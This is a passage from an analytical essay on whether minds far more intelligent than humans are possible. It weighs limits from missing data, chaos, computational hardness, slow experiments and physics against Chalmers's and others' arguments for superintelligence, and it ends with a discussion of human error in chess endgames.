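In this poll, his support could be anywhere from 0.7%, if everyone who didn't answer opposed him, to 99.4%, if they all supported him. Contacting a million more people in the same way would not narrow this range, because about the same share of them wouldn't answer. Thinking harder about the answers wouldn't narrow it either, since every figure in the range is consistent with them.

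To do better, a pollster needs either a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Pollsters usually assume that nonrespondents resemble respondents of the same age, education and so on. That turns the range into a single figure, but Dominitz and Manski don't find the assumption credible. A weaker assumption would be that support in the two groups differs by at most some number of percentage points. If that limit is five points, Trump's support was between 49.5% and 59.3%, and if it is three, between 51.4% and 57.4%. So whether we can conclude that he had a majority depends on an assumption that the poll can't check. Manski calls the general principle, that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

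Medicine has the same problem, but no survey could fix it, because doctors can never observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Climate scientists have only one climate history to compare their models with, and several models fit it reasonably well.

Dominitz and Manski conclude that current AI isn't on course to do better than people at finding credible assumptions. Their evidence is that machine-learning researchers who work on missing data mostly publish methods for filling the gaps with artificial values, relying on the same assumption as pollsters. They limit the conclusion to the present kind of AI and add that it would be foolhardy to claim that no other form of intelligence could ever find a better approach.

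The calculated range is sound and applies to any mind that has no information beyond the poll. The conclusion about machines is weaker, because the way researchers fill gaps in a table of data is poor evidence of how well a trained system could reason about why people hang up on pollsters.

People have also overcome missing data by having a good idea. Suppose half of a group of patients get treatment A and half get treatment B. With no further assumptions, the share who would recover if everyone got A could lie anywhere in a range 50 percentage points wide. If doctors assign the treatments at random, they have good reason to think that the two groups are alike. In a large trial where nobody drops out, randomization shrinks the range to almost nothing, with no extra patients or calculation. Dominitz and Manski accept that randomization works in such ideal trials, but point out that real trials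 are seldom ideal. We don't know how many ideas as good as randomization remain to be found, but a better mind would be useful for finding them.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, any error in measuring the starting point grows until the forecast is worthless. If errors double every d days, the initial error is e, and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches E, then the forecast lasts for

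T = d × log₂(E / e)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about twenty days, because the errors would need about ten more doublings to grow as large (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Measuring it a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by about forty days. The accuracy of the measurements would limit the forecast even for someone who understood the atmosphere perfectly.

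The formula does allow forecasts of any length, for anyone who can measure precisely enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the weather doesn't allow even that. Small swirls of air change much faster than large weather systems, and errors in them grow faster too. If instruments can see features half as large as before, forecasters gain only the time that an error takes to spread from the new smallest size to the old one. In a standard theory of turbulence, that time falls to about 63% of its previous value with each halving of size. So if errors take five days to spread through the largest systems, then even infinitely fine measurement would give a forecast of

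5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 13.5 days

Lorenz's own calculation also gave a limit of a little over two weeks, and most meteorologists have since accepted about two weeks.

Forecasters haven't reached this limit yet. The *Financial Times* article *Is the world becoming more predictable?* reports that the best seven-day forecasts made with AI are now as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980. Better sensors, more data and much more computing power contributed. If errors double every two days, cutting the initial error to a quarter should extend forecasts by four days.

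Recent work with machine-learned weather models has raised the question of whether the two-week limit is real. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather. For dates throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched as closely as possible the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

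Nobody could use this method to make a real forecast, because finding the right adjustments requires knowing the weather that follows. Some of the gain also came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21% at most. In 2023, Selz and Craig gave Pangu-Weather very small starting errors and found that they grew more slowly than they do in models based on physics. A model with that fault would make the weather look predictable for far longer than it is, so the two-week limit may well stand.

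Control may be possible even where prediction fails. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, contrasts the Wright brothers with their rival Samuel Langley. Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, but his aeroplane, which was supposed to be stable by itself, fell into the Potomac. The Wrights were bicycle mechanics who knew that a rider keeps an unstable machine upright by constantly correcting it, and they designed their aeroplane on that principle.

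A mind that notices changes sooner and responds to them better can reach its goals without a long forecast. For example, a child can ride a bicycle to school by correcting wobbles as they happen, even though nobody can predict the bicycle's path ten minutes ahead from its first wobble.

### Problems too large to search

Some problems are hard even when all the information is available. Suppose a government has to decide which of n projects to fund, and the value of each depends on which others go ahead. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so each extra project doubles the work of checking them all. If a computer could handle 50 projects, one a thousand times as powerful could handle only about 60. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) applies this to decisions in general, arguing that so many real-world variables affect one another that no physically possible computer could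 work through all the outcomes.

A better method can gain more from extra computing than exhaustive search can. The satisfiability problem asks whether any combination of yes-or-no values for n variables meets a list of conditions. When each condition involves three of the variables, exhaustive search takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so a thousandfold more computing adds about ten variables. The fastest methods with a guarantee take roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, so the same increase adds about 26. This improvement came entirely from people thinking of cleverer methods.

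Most computer scientists think the number of steps needed to solve this problem must grow exponentially. This conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has not been proved. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI models produced in 2026. If one is correct, the number of steps grows more slowly than any exponential, though perhaps still too fast for large problems.

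Moreover, the conjecture is about worst cases. A problem can be hopeless in the worst case and manageable in nearly all the cases that people care about. Take the travelling salesman problem, Deutsch's example of a problem that would outlast the universe. For a round trip through 85,900 places, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Yet in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues solved a problem of that size, which came from the manufacture of computer chips, and proved that no shorter route exists. In outline, the method works like this:

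1. Find a good route by starting with any route and improving it bit by bit.
2. Drop the requirement of a single round trip and keep only some easier conditions, for example that every place has two links. A computer can quickly find the shortest solution to this easier problem. The true shortest route can't be any shorter than that, so the solution gives a lower bound.
3. Look for a condition that every real route meets and this solution breaks. Add it and solve again, which raises the bound.
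4. When this stops working, split the problem into cases, such as routes that use a particular link and routes that don't, and continue with each.
5. Once the bound reaches the length of the route from step 1, that route is the shortest.

The whole computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, but checking every route would have been impossible. Finding a route one percent longer than the shortest would have taken far less time.

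The example doesn't generalize to every hard problem. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases too, and greater intelligence might not help much against a good cipher. But most problems in engineering or logistics weren't designed to be hard. They have structure that a clever method can use, and a good answer is usually almost as useful as the perfect one.

Two theorems from the 1930s set limits that no amount of time or computing could remove. Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a computer could list them, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop, which is why no computer can run AIXI.

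People have no way around Gödel's incompleteness theorem or Turing's halting theorem. From a given set of axioms, a mathematician can't prove any statement that a machine could never prove, and no human has a general method for telling which programs stop. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see the truth of a statement that a given machine can't prove. But to see this, they would need to know that the machine's axioms are consistent, and people can be wrong about that. The theorems also allow one mathematician to prove a thousand times as much as another, so they don't limit intelligence to near the human level.

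### Waiting for experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most valuable new knowledge will require experiments on people and organizations, from drug trials to economic policies. They expect "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" because societies will not, and should not, allow AI developers to scale up such experiments quickly.

Mukunda thinks that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in programming, mathematics and weather forecasting. But in curing cancer, feedback is slow because living bodies take years to respond. More intelligence might increase the share of attempts that succeed, he writes, but it can't avoid that delay. He also expects each further advance to be harder. He cites a study which found that the research effort needed to double chip density has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

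The underlying arithmetic is Amdahl's law, which engineers use for computers. If a share s of a job's time can't be sped up, the whole job can become at most 1/s times as fast. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, eight of them spent waiting for patients to respond. A mind that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years, making development only 1.25 times as fast.

That is a good argument about speed, but Mukunda concedes more than he seems to notice in his remark about the hit rate. If one in ten of the drugs that enter trials works, someone who could choose them so well that half worked would get five times as many treatments from the same number of trials, without making any trial shorter. Anyone who says this is impossible would have to show that people already choose nearly as well as the existing evidence allows.

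The number of experiments a learner needs also depends on the learner. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, as an example of slow feedback. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice. Both use the same roads, so the roads don't force every learner to take two decades. This is fair, but teenagers start with sixteen years of experience in seeing and moving, and developers of self-driving cars also have to prove to regulators that a whole fleet is safe.

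Mukunda's main historical example is the Manhattan Project. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which had some of the best physicists in the world, accounted for 4% of the cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have made the bomb, but also that there would have been no bomb without them.

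Los Alamos's share of the Manhattan Project's cost is a poor measure of what thinking contributed, because a good idea can save more money when a project needs huge factories. The project cost almost $2 billion, including about $80 million for Los Alamos and about $1.6 billion for the plants. An idea that made the plants 5% cheaper would have saved about as much as was spent on Los Alamos.

### Testing the predictions

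By 2026, researchers had some evidence on both of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. On persuasion, *AI is not normal technology* (2026) cites a controlled experiment from 2025, in which Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. When GPT-4 was given some personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. But the human debaters were ordinary volunteers, not the trained debaters the prediction was about.

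The prediction was also about getting people to act against their own self-interest, which changing one's mind in a debate doesn't require. The essay mentions several suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots, and these would be acts against self-interest. But such cases don't show whether a trained human would have had less influence, and an experiment to test the exact prediction would be hard to run ethically.

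Success in a conversation may also not lead to success in the world. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, finds that people overestimated generative AI's effect on the 2024 elections. Reaching the right voters is difficult however persuasive the message is, and voters' circumstances and loyalties affect their votes more than any message does.

The prediction about forecasting still held in 2026, but it may not hold for much longer. *AI is not normal technology* cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the forecasts of people and AI models. The models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the superforecasters. That gap equals about a year of progress at the recent rate, and the institute's straight-line projection had the models matching the superforecasters by the middle of 2027.

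Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) compared forecasts of whether a new research initiative would halve the number of colds people catch by 2040. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance, in a five-minute run that cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. The FutureSearch forecast matched that of a human superforecaster, who said 5% to 10%, depending on how one reads the question. Nobody will know until 2040 whether this pessimism was justified, and all three could have made the same mistake.

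Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, because they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and a draw is consistent with that. If the best human teams are close to the irreducible error, as their view implies, AI should improve quickly until it matches them and then slow down sharply, because little is left to gain. If AI passes the best teams without slowing down, the teams weren't near the limit. A few more years of contests could show which happens, provided that the human teams don't use the AI systems they are competing with.

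In their *Guide*, published before the 2026 results, they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their view, because that view is mainly about how slowly people and institutions adopt new technology. This argument may be right about the economic effects of AI. But their claim about irreducible error is separate, and it could be false even if adoption took decades.

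### Equal scores, unequal minds

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) suggests that there is a limit to how good forecasting can get, but that AI will still become far better than people at most other things, a position the two sides tend to overlook. It compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game in which the cards decide everything and the players make no choices. No AI will ever be better than a four-year-old at Candy Land, because the game involves no skill.

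If the world limits how well anyone can do at a task, it also limits what we can learn about minds from that task. Two forecasters may both score 0.21 on events with a 70% chance even if one is a far better mathematician. A weather service can also improve its forecasts by buying better sensors, without anyone there becoming more intelligent. Similar limits would have to hold across most intellectual tasks, at close to the human level, before they gave us reason to doubt that intelligence can be substantially improved.

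A small gain in score can also bring a large gain in results. Suppose that a betting market gives each of a long series of events a 50% chance, and that their real chance is 55%. Someone who knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.2475 against the market's 0.25, a 1% difference that would hardly show in a contest. But if that person bets a tenth of their money on each event at even odds, the money typically grows by about 0.5% per bet. After 2,300 bets it has grown about 100,000-fold, ignoring fees and the effect of large bets on prices. According to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen claims to have multiplied its seed money by that factor on Kalshi, a prediction market. If the claim is true, it wouldn't necessarily have required forecasts much more accurate than the market's.

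The argument that the world limits what intelligence can achieve is also much stronger for some fields than for others. It is strongest for predicting elections a year away and the weather next month. It is weaker for mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for patients to respond to treatment or work around missing survey answers. Mukunda, who doubts that AI will transform medicine as fast as its developers hope, accepts that AI is progressing rapidly in mathematics.

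## The view that far more intelligent systems are possible

Many philosophers and AI researchers think minds could exist that far surpass ours in most fields. Some of their arguments describe how people could build such a mind. Others reason from how evolution produced human minds, or compare the brain with what physics allows a computer to do.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the most careful argument of the first kind in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). He turns Good's idea of machines that design better machines into premises that a critic can reject one at a time. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

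1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of the next two. He also assumes that no event, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next system, prevents capable designers from using their abilities. Such an event could stop anyone from building AI++ without making it impossible. Premises 1 and 2 matter most for whether intelligence can be substantially improved, because an AI+ would already be a substantial improvement.

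Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine whose parts follow physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough that the simulation behaves like a person. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too.

Chalmers later gave the argument from evolution less weight. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he discusses an objection by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. We wouldn't notice, because intelligent observers exist only on planets where it did evolve. Simulating a brain avoids this problem, since brains already exist, however unlikely their evolution was.

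### Methods that can be extended

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Simulating a brain may not be either, because making the simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the intelligence of the original brain. Chalmers still expects simulated brains to help people find an extendible method, because researchers could modify and experiment on them.

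Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because designers can rewrite the program, lengthen the training or improve the selection. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which developers continually extend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by a factor of 2.5, and program efficiency by a factor of 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute".

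This supports Chalmers's guess about the method, but a method that has worked below the human level could stop working near it. Some researchers suspect, for example, that systems trained on human writing can't form concepts that people lack.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 needs only a small extension, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods for themselves. The extension has to take a system from the level of an average person to beyond the best one, but this may not require a large change in design, because human brains already vary that much while sharing nearly the same design.

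### From slightly better to far better

For premise 3, Chalmers imagines a series of systems, each designed by the previous one and more intelligent than it by at least a fixed amount. If each is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the last is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. This relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains were instead 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

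These percentages assume that intelligence can be measured in units. Chalmers points out that the argument would also work with a more specific ability, such as programming. The ability would have to help systems create others with more of it, and some ability we care about would have to grow along with it.

He names three "structural obstacles" that could make the argument fail:

- **Limits in intelligence space.** We may be at or near the highest possible level of intelligence.
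- **Failure of takeoff.** Higher levels may exist, but we may not be intelligent enough to build a system that reaches them.
- **Diminishing returns.** Each generation may improve on the last by less and less.

He also accepts that the proportionality thesis could fail if intelligence and design ability are only weakly correlated, since a more intelligent system might not then be a better designer. A critic can dispute the argument at any of these points, but only a limit in intelligence space would make much better minds impossible. If takeoff failed, we would be like Hall's chimpanzees, who will never build even a chimp-level AI even though human minds are possible.

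Chalmers agrees that physics and the theory of computation set some limit on intelligence, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI++ would have to compute what no Turing machine can, and that ordinary AI could never create such a system. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be Turing machines, so other Turing machines could be much more intelligent than Einstein.

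On diminishing returns, he says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that one example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns stay high. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer.

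Both objections are fair and leave premise 3 with little support, but they don't affect premise 2. Chalmers himself says he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and that its possibility may depend largely on whether the proportionality thesis is true.

### The first workable design

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization, and that we did so because we got there first. This is a reason to expect that greater intelligence than ours is possible, and it doesn't depend on what anyone can build.

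The argument is that our ancestors' abilities grew over millions of years, and civilization began soon after one species became barely capable of it. People started farming about 12,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have improved the brain much since. We should therefore expect to be only slightly more intelligent than civilization requires. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that brains in our lineage grew to several times their earlier size without any sign that further improvement was becoming much harder. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also treat the human brain as an early design in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

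Even McDermott, who sees little reason to think AI++ possible, agrees that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilization were also the most that is possible. But the first working version of something can be nearly as good as its successors. Some of the earliest wheels were already close to round, although the first aeroplanes flew at only about 50 kilometres an hour. Chollet's image of the nearly perfect ball implies that minds are like wheels, with little room for improvement. So the argument gives us a good reason not to assume that evolution reached the highest possible intelligence, but not much idea of how much higher intelligence could go.

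### What digital systems could do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which increase with more computing power:

- **Input and output.** Current models can read several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed.** Better hardware lets a system think faster or follow more lines of thought at once.
- **Memory.** A system can keep far more in mind than a person can, and memorize large parts of the internet.
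- **Independence from hardware.** A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer.
- **Exact copying.** A copy has everything the original has learned, and its owners can pause it, store it or restart it.
- **Shared experience.** Copies can pass on what they learn in full, without having to put it into words.

They also name some disadvantages. Analogue processing of the kind brains use could in principle need less energy than digital processing. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. If so, a machine without that constraint might not form such models.

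Their definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks, even if each group spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must also finish at least about ten times sooner. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology avoids the problem that arose with Chollet's external tools, since people with unlimited time could otherwise build a superintelligence and have it do the task.

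Suppose that 30,000 experts work for ten years, for a total of 300,000 years of work. The system has to match this in one year. An expert works about 2,000 hours a year, and a machine can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, so the job would take around 68,000 copies of a system that works as well and as fast as one expert. If each copy ran 100 times faster, fewer than 700 would be enough. This estimate counts only hours of thinking, not the time that experiments take, and it holds only if the work of many copies adds up as well as the work of many experts.

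Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI would level off near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". With that qualification, their claim could hold even if no single system were better than a person. They find it hard to see how millions or billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, could fail to be superintelligent.

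People disagree about whether doubling the number of copies of an AI researcher doubles the research effort. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, assume by default that research effort grows in proportion to the computing power available to run AI researchers. When the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that AI systems running in parallel are identical, whereas two human researchers bring different ideas and training. The reply was that a company that keeps hiring people has to accept ever weaker candidates, but every copy of a talented engineer is as good as the first and can retrain in a new subject. The reader answered that a company staffed only by her copies would share all of her blind spots.

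The answer probably depends on the job. A thousand Avas could test a thousand known ideas about as well as a thousand different people, but if Ava has overlooked the right idea, her copies may overlook it too. Developers could reduce the problem by training each copy differently, or by mixing systems with different designs.

### How far brains are from the physical limits

Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer chip performs billions of steps a second. At 200 firings and 2 billion steps a second, the chip is ten million times faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and an optical fibre carries them at about 200 million metres a second. A nerve signal therefore takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and in that time a signal in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres.

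Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a digital mind could think ten thousand times faster than a human, enough to do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. A chip can take a billion steps a second, while a neuron spikes a hundred times a second. That is a ratio of ten million, but they allow 1,000 steps for the chip to imitate what one neuron does between spikes.

Energy sets another limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature T and on Boltzmann's constant k. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

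k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second.

To find out how close the brain is to this limit, we would need to know how much computing it does. Joseph Carlsmith estimated this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

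The figure of 7 × 10²¹ counts bit erasures and the figure of 10¹⁵ counts operations, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the brain is seven million times less efficient than physics allows. An ordinary circuit erases many bits each time it multiplies two numbers. If it erases 10,000, the ratio falls from seven million to 700.

| Operations per second needed to match a brain | Minimum power | Brain's 20 watts as a multiple of this |
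|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.0003 watts | about 67,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.03 watts | about 670 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 watts | about 7 |

If a circuit could manage with fewer erasures, there would be more room for improvement. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and in principle a computer could do most of its work without erasing any. But Carlsmith's numbers describe what a computer would need to match the brain's performance, not what goes on inside the brain. The comparison is consistent with a more efficient machine being possible, but we can't tell from it whether the improvement could be sevenfold or a hundred-thousandfold.

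Current chips are far from Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 700 watts. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, the brain does the same work on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of the power. But a machine can use more power than a brain. A 100-megawatt data centre could power about 140,000 of these chips, leaving aside cooling and other equipment.

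Communication between chips limits how fast a mind spread over many of them can run. Running a brain-sized program 10,000 times faster than a brain would take about 10,000 H100s working together. If they had to exchange results once for every millisecond of the brain's activity, they would have only 100 nanoseconds for each exchange, enough time for a signal to travel 20 metres in an optical fibre. Networks between today's chips take roughly a microsecond to deliver a message, which would limit the speed-up to about a thousandfold. Physics allows a greater speed-up, but engineers would have to build a much more compact machine to achieve it.

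Genewein and colleagues also mention Bremermann's limit on how fast matter can compute. The limit is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, which is too high to constrain anything like a brain.

### What speed leaves open

These numbers are strong evidence that a mind could be much faster than ours, but much weaker evidence that it could think better thoughts with the same time and resources. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If it wouldn't, speed can't make up for every difference in the quality of thought.

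Chalmers thinks speed and numbers might be enough to come close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Speed alone wouldn't allow this, because it would take a speed-up of about 160 million, and even the raw speed ratio between chips and neurons is only ten million. At 10,000 times human speed, five years of thinking would take a little over four hours. But the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants, which thinking alone could not have built in that time.

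Still, a team that could do five years of theoretical physics in four hours would far outperform any human group in the field. If the same were true in most other intellectual fields, that would be a substantial improvement even with no advance in the quality of thought. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible has to either deny that machines can ever match people or explain why a machine that did could not run faster.

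### Objections to sustained growth

Thorstad mainly argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing that quickly. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, so many advocates assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months.

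Thorstad compares this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known model from 1960, it became infinite in 2026, but it is actually a little over 8 billion. Since fast growth often levels off, he thinks a claim as strong as the singularity hypothesis needs very strong evidence. He gives four further reasons for doubt.

Most importantly, good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Bostrom assumes that computers improved at a steady rate while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort needed to keep chips improving rose 18-fold, as in the study Mukunda cites.

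Genewein and colleagues answer that training more human researchers is expensive and takes years, but 18 times as many artificial ones need only 18 times the computing power. If computing power grew tenfold a year, that would take about 15 months. Thorstad responds that ideas run out because of the problem, whoever is working on it. Both points can be true, because a sudden increase in researchers could bring a burst of progress and the remaining ideas could still get harder to find afterwards. Artificial researchers would also have to wait for their experiments to finish.

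Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since by Amdahl's law the steps that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole process can run. He points to physical constraints too, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. This is a good reason to expect that transistors can't keep shrinking. But it limits one kind of hardware, and a designer can also use more chips, arrange them differently or write better programs.

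Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues (2022) on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

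This result depends partly on the unit, because the gains in chess and Go are linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. Thorstad can still fairly ask his opponents which unit they mean, and why doubling intelligence in that unit should double the ability to design better systems.

### Possible without being explosive

Whether progress would be explosive depends on how quickly research gets harder. In the kind of model that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use, the important number is r, which tells us how many times the efficiency of software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the hardware stays the same, and that a doubling of efficiency doubles the research done each month. Then progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. One estimate that they use has a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42,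 after a reader corrected a misprint. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 22 months | 22 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.42 | 2.4 months | 3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient in every row. The rows differ only in how long this takes, so someone sure there will be no explosion could still expect the same final result. The model doesn't show whether software has that much room for improvement, because it assumes a constant r. If r fell towards zero, as it would near a ceiling, progress would stop. Greater efficiency also isn't the same as greater intelligence, though it can let a program run faster or in more copies.

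Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and find the arguments for the weak version considerably more convincing. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly and quickly change what AI systems can do.

Thorstad says his objections don't show that the singularity hypothesis is physically impossible. He also grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He worries about research that goes many orders of magnitude further. Building a system that outperforms the best scientists, engineers and strategists might require only the smaller advance.

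## How close people come to the best possible performance

The three views differ on how far people are from the best possible performance, whether evolution left room for better minds, and whether we can learn anything about more intelligent systems from weaker ones. If people are already near the limit at most intellectual tasks, even a much better mind could do only slightly better at them.

We can investigate how close people come to the best possible performance without building a generally intelligent system. We choose a task whose best possible result someone can calculate, and measure how far people fall short of it. For example, most adults soon learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, which is the best anyone can do against a perfect opponent. If nobody can calculate the best result but a narrow program beats people, then people fall short of the best result by at least as much as they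 fall short of the program.

### Perfect play in chess endgames

Chess is too large for anyone to calculate perfect play from the first move, but computers have done so for positions with only a few pieces left. They work backwards from the end of the game:

1. List every position with at most six pieces, and mark it as lost if the player to move is in checkmate.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
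3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

The resulting table correctly evaluates every move in these positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used such a table to check 880,000 decisions by top tournament players and 24.6 million by amateurs playing online, mostly in very fast games. A move counted as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

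The share of the available moves that were blunders had a large effect on how often people blundered. A simple formula fits the data fairly well. It treats players as choosing at random, but with each sound move c times as likely as each blunder. If a share b of the moves are blunders, the chance of blundering is

b / (b + c(1 − b))

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these blunder rates:

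| Share of moves that are blunders | Random choice | Amateurs | Top tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8% |

The best chess players are almost perfect in safe positions, but they are clearly imperfect when most of the possible moves are blunders. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were.

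Small error rates add up here too. A player who makes 30 decisions with a 1% error rate on each has a 26% chance of at least one blunder. Chess textbooks also cover these positions at length, and a full board is much harder.

### The rating of a perfect chess player

We can compare people and programs over whole games of chess by their ratings. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are rated in the 3600s. A gap of more than 700 points means odds of over 50 to 1 against Carlsen. These odds are rough, because people and programs mostly compete separately, and ratings from separate groups of players aren't strictly comparable.

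It is harder to tell how much higher a perfect player would be. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, rated players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. A program estimated how much each move lost compared with the best one available. Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, then fitted a line to the average errors of players with known ratings:

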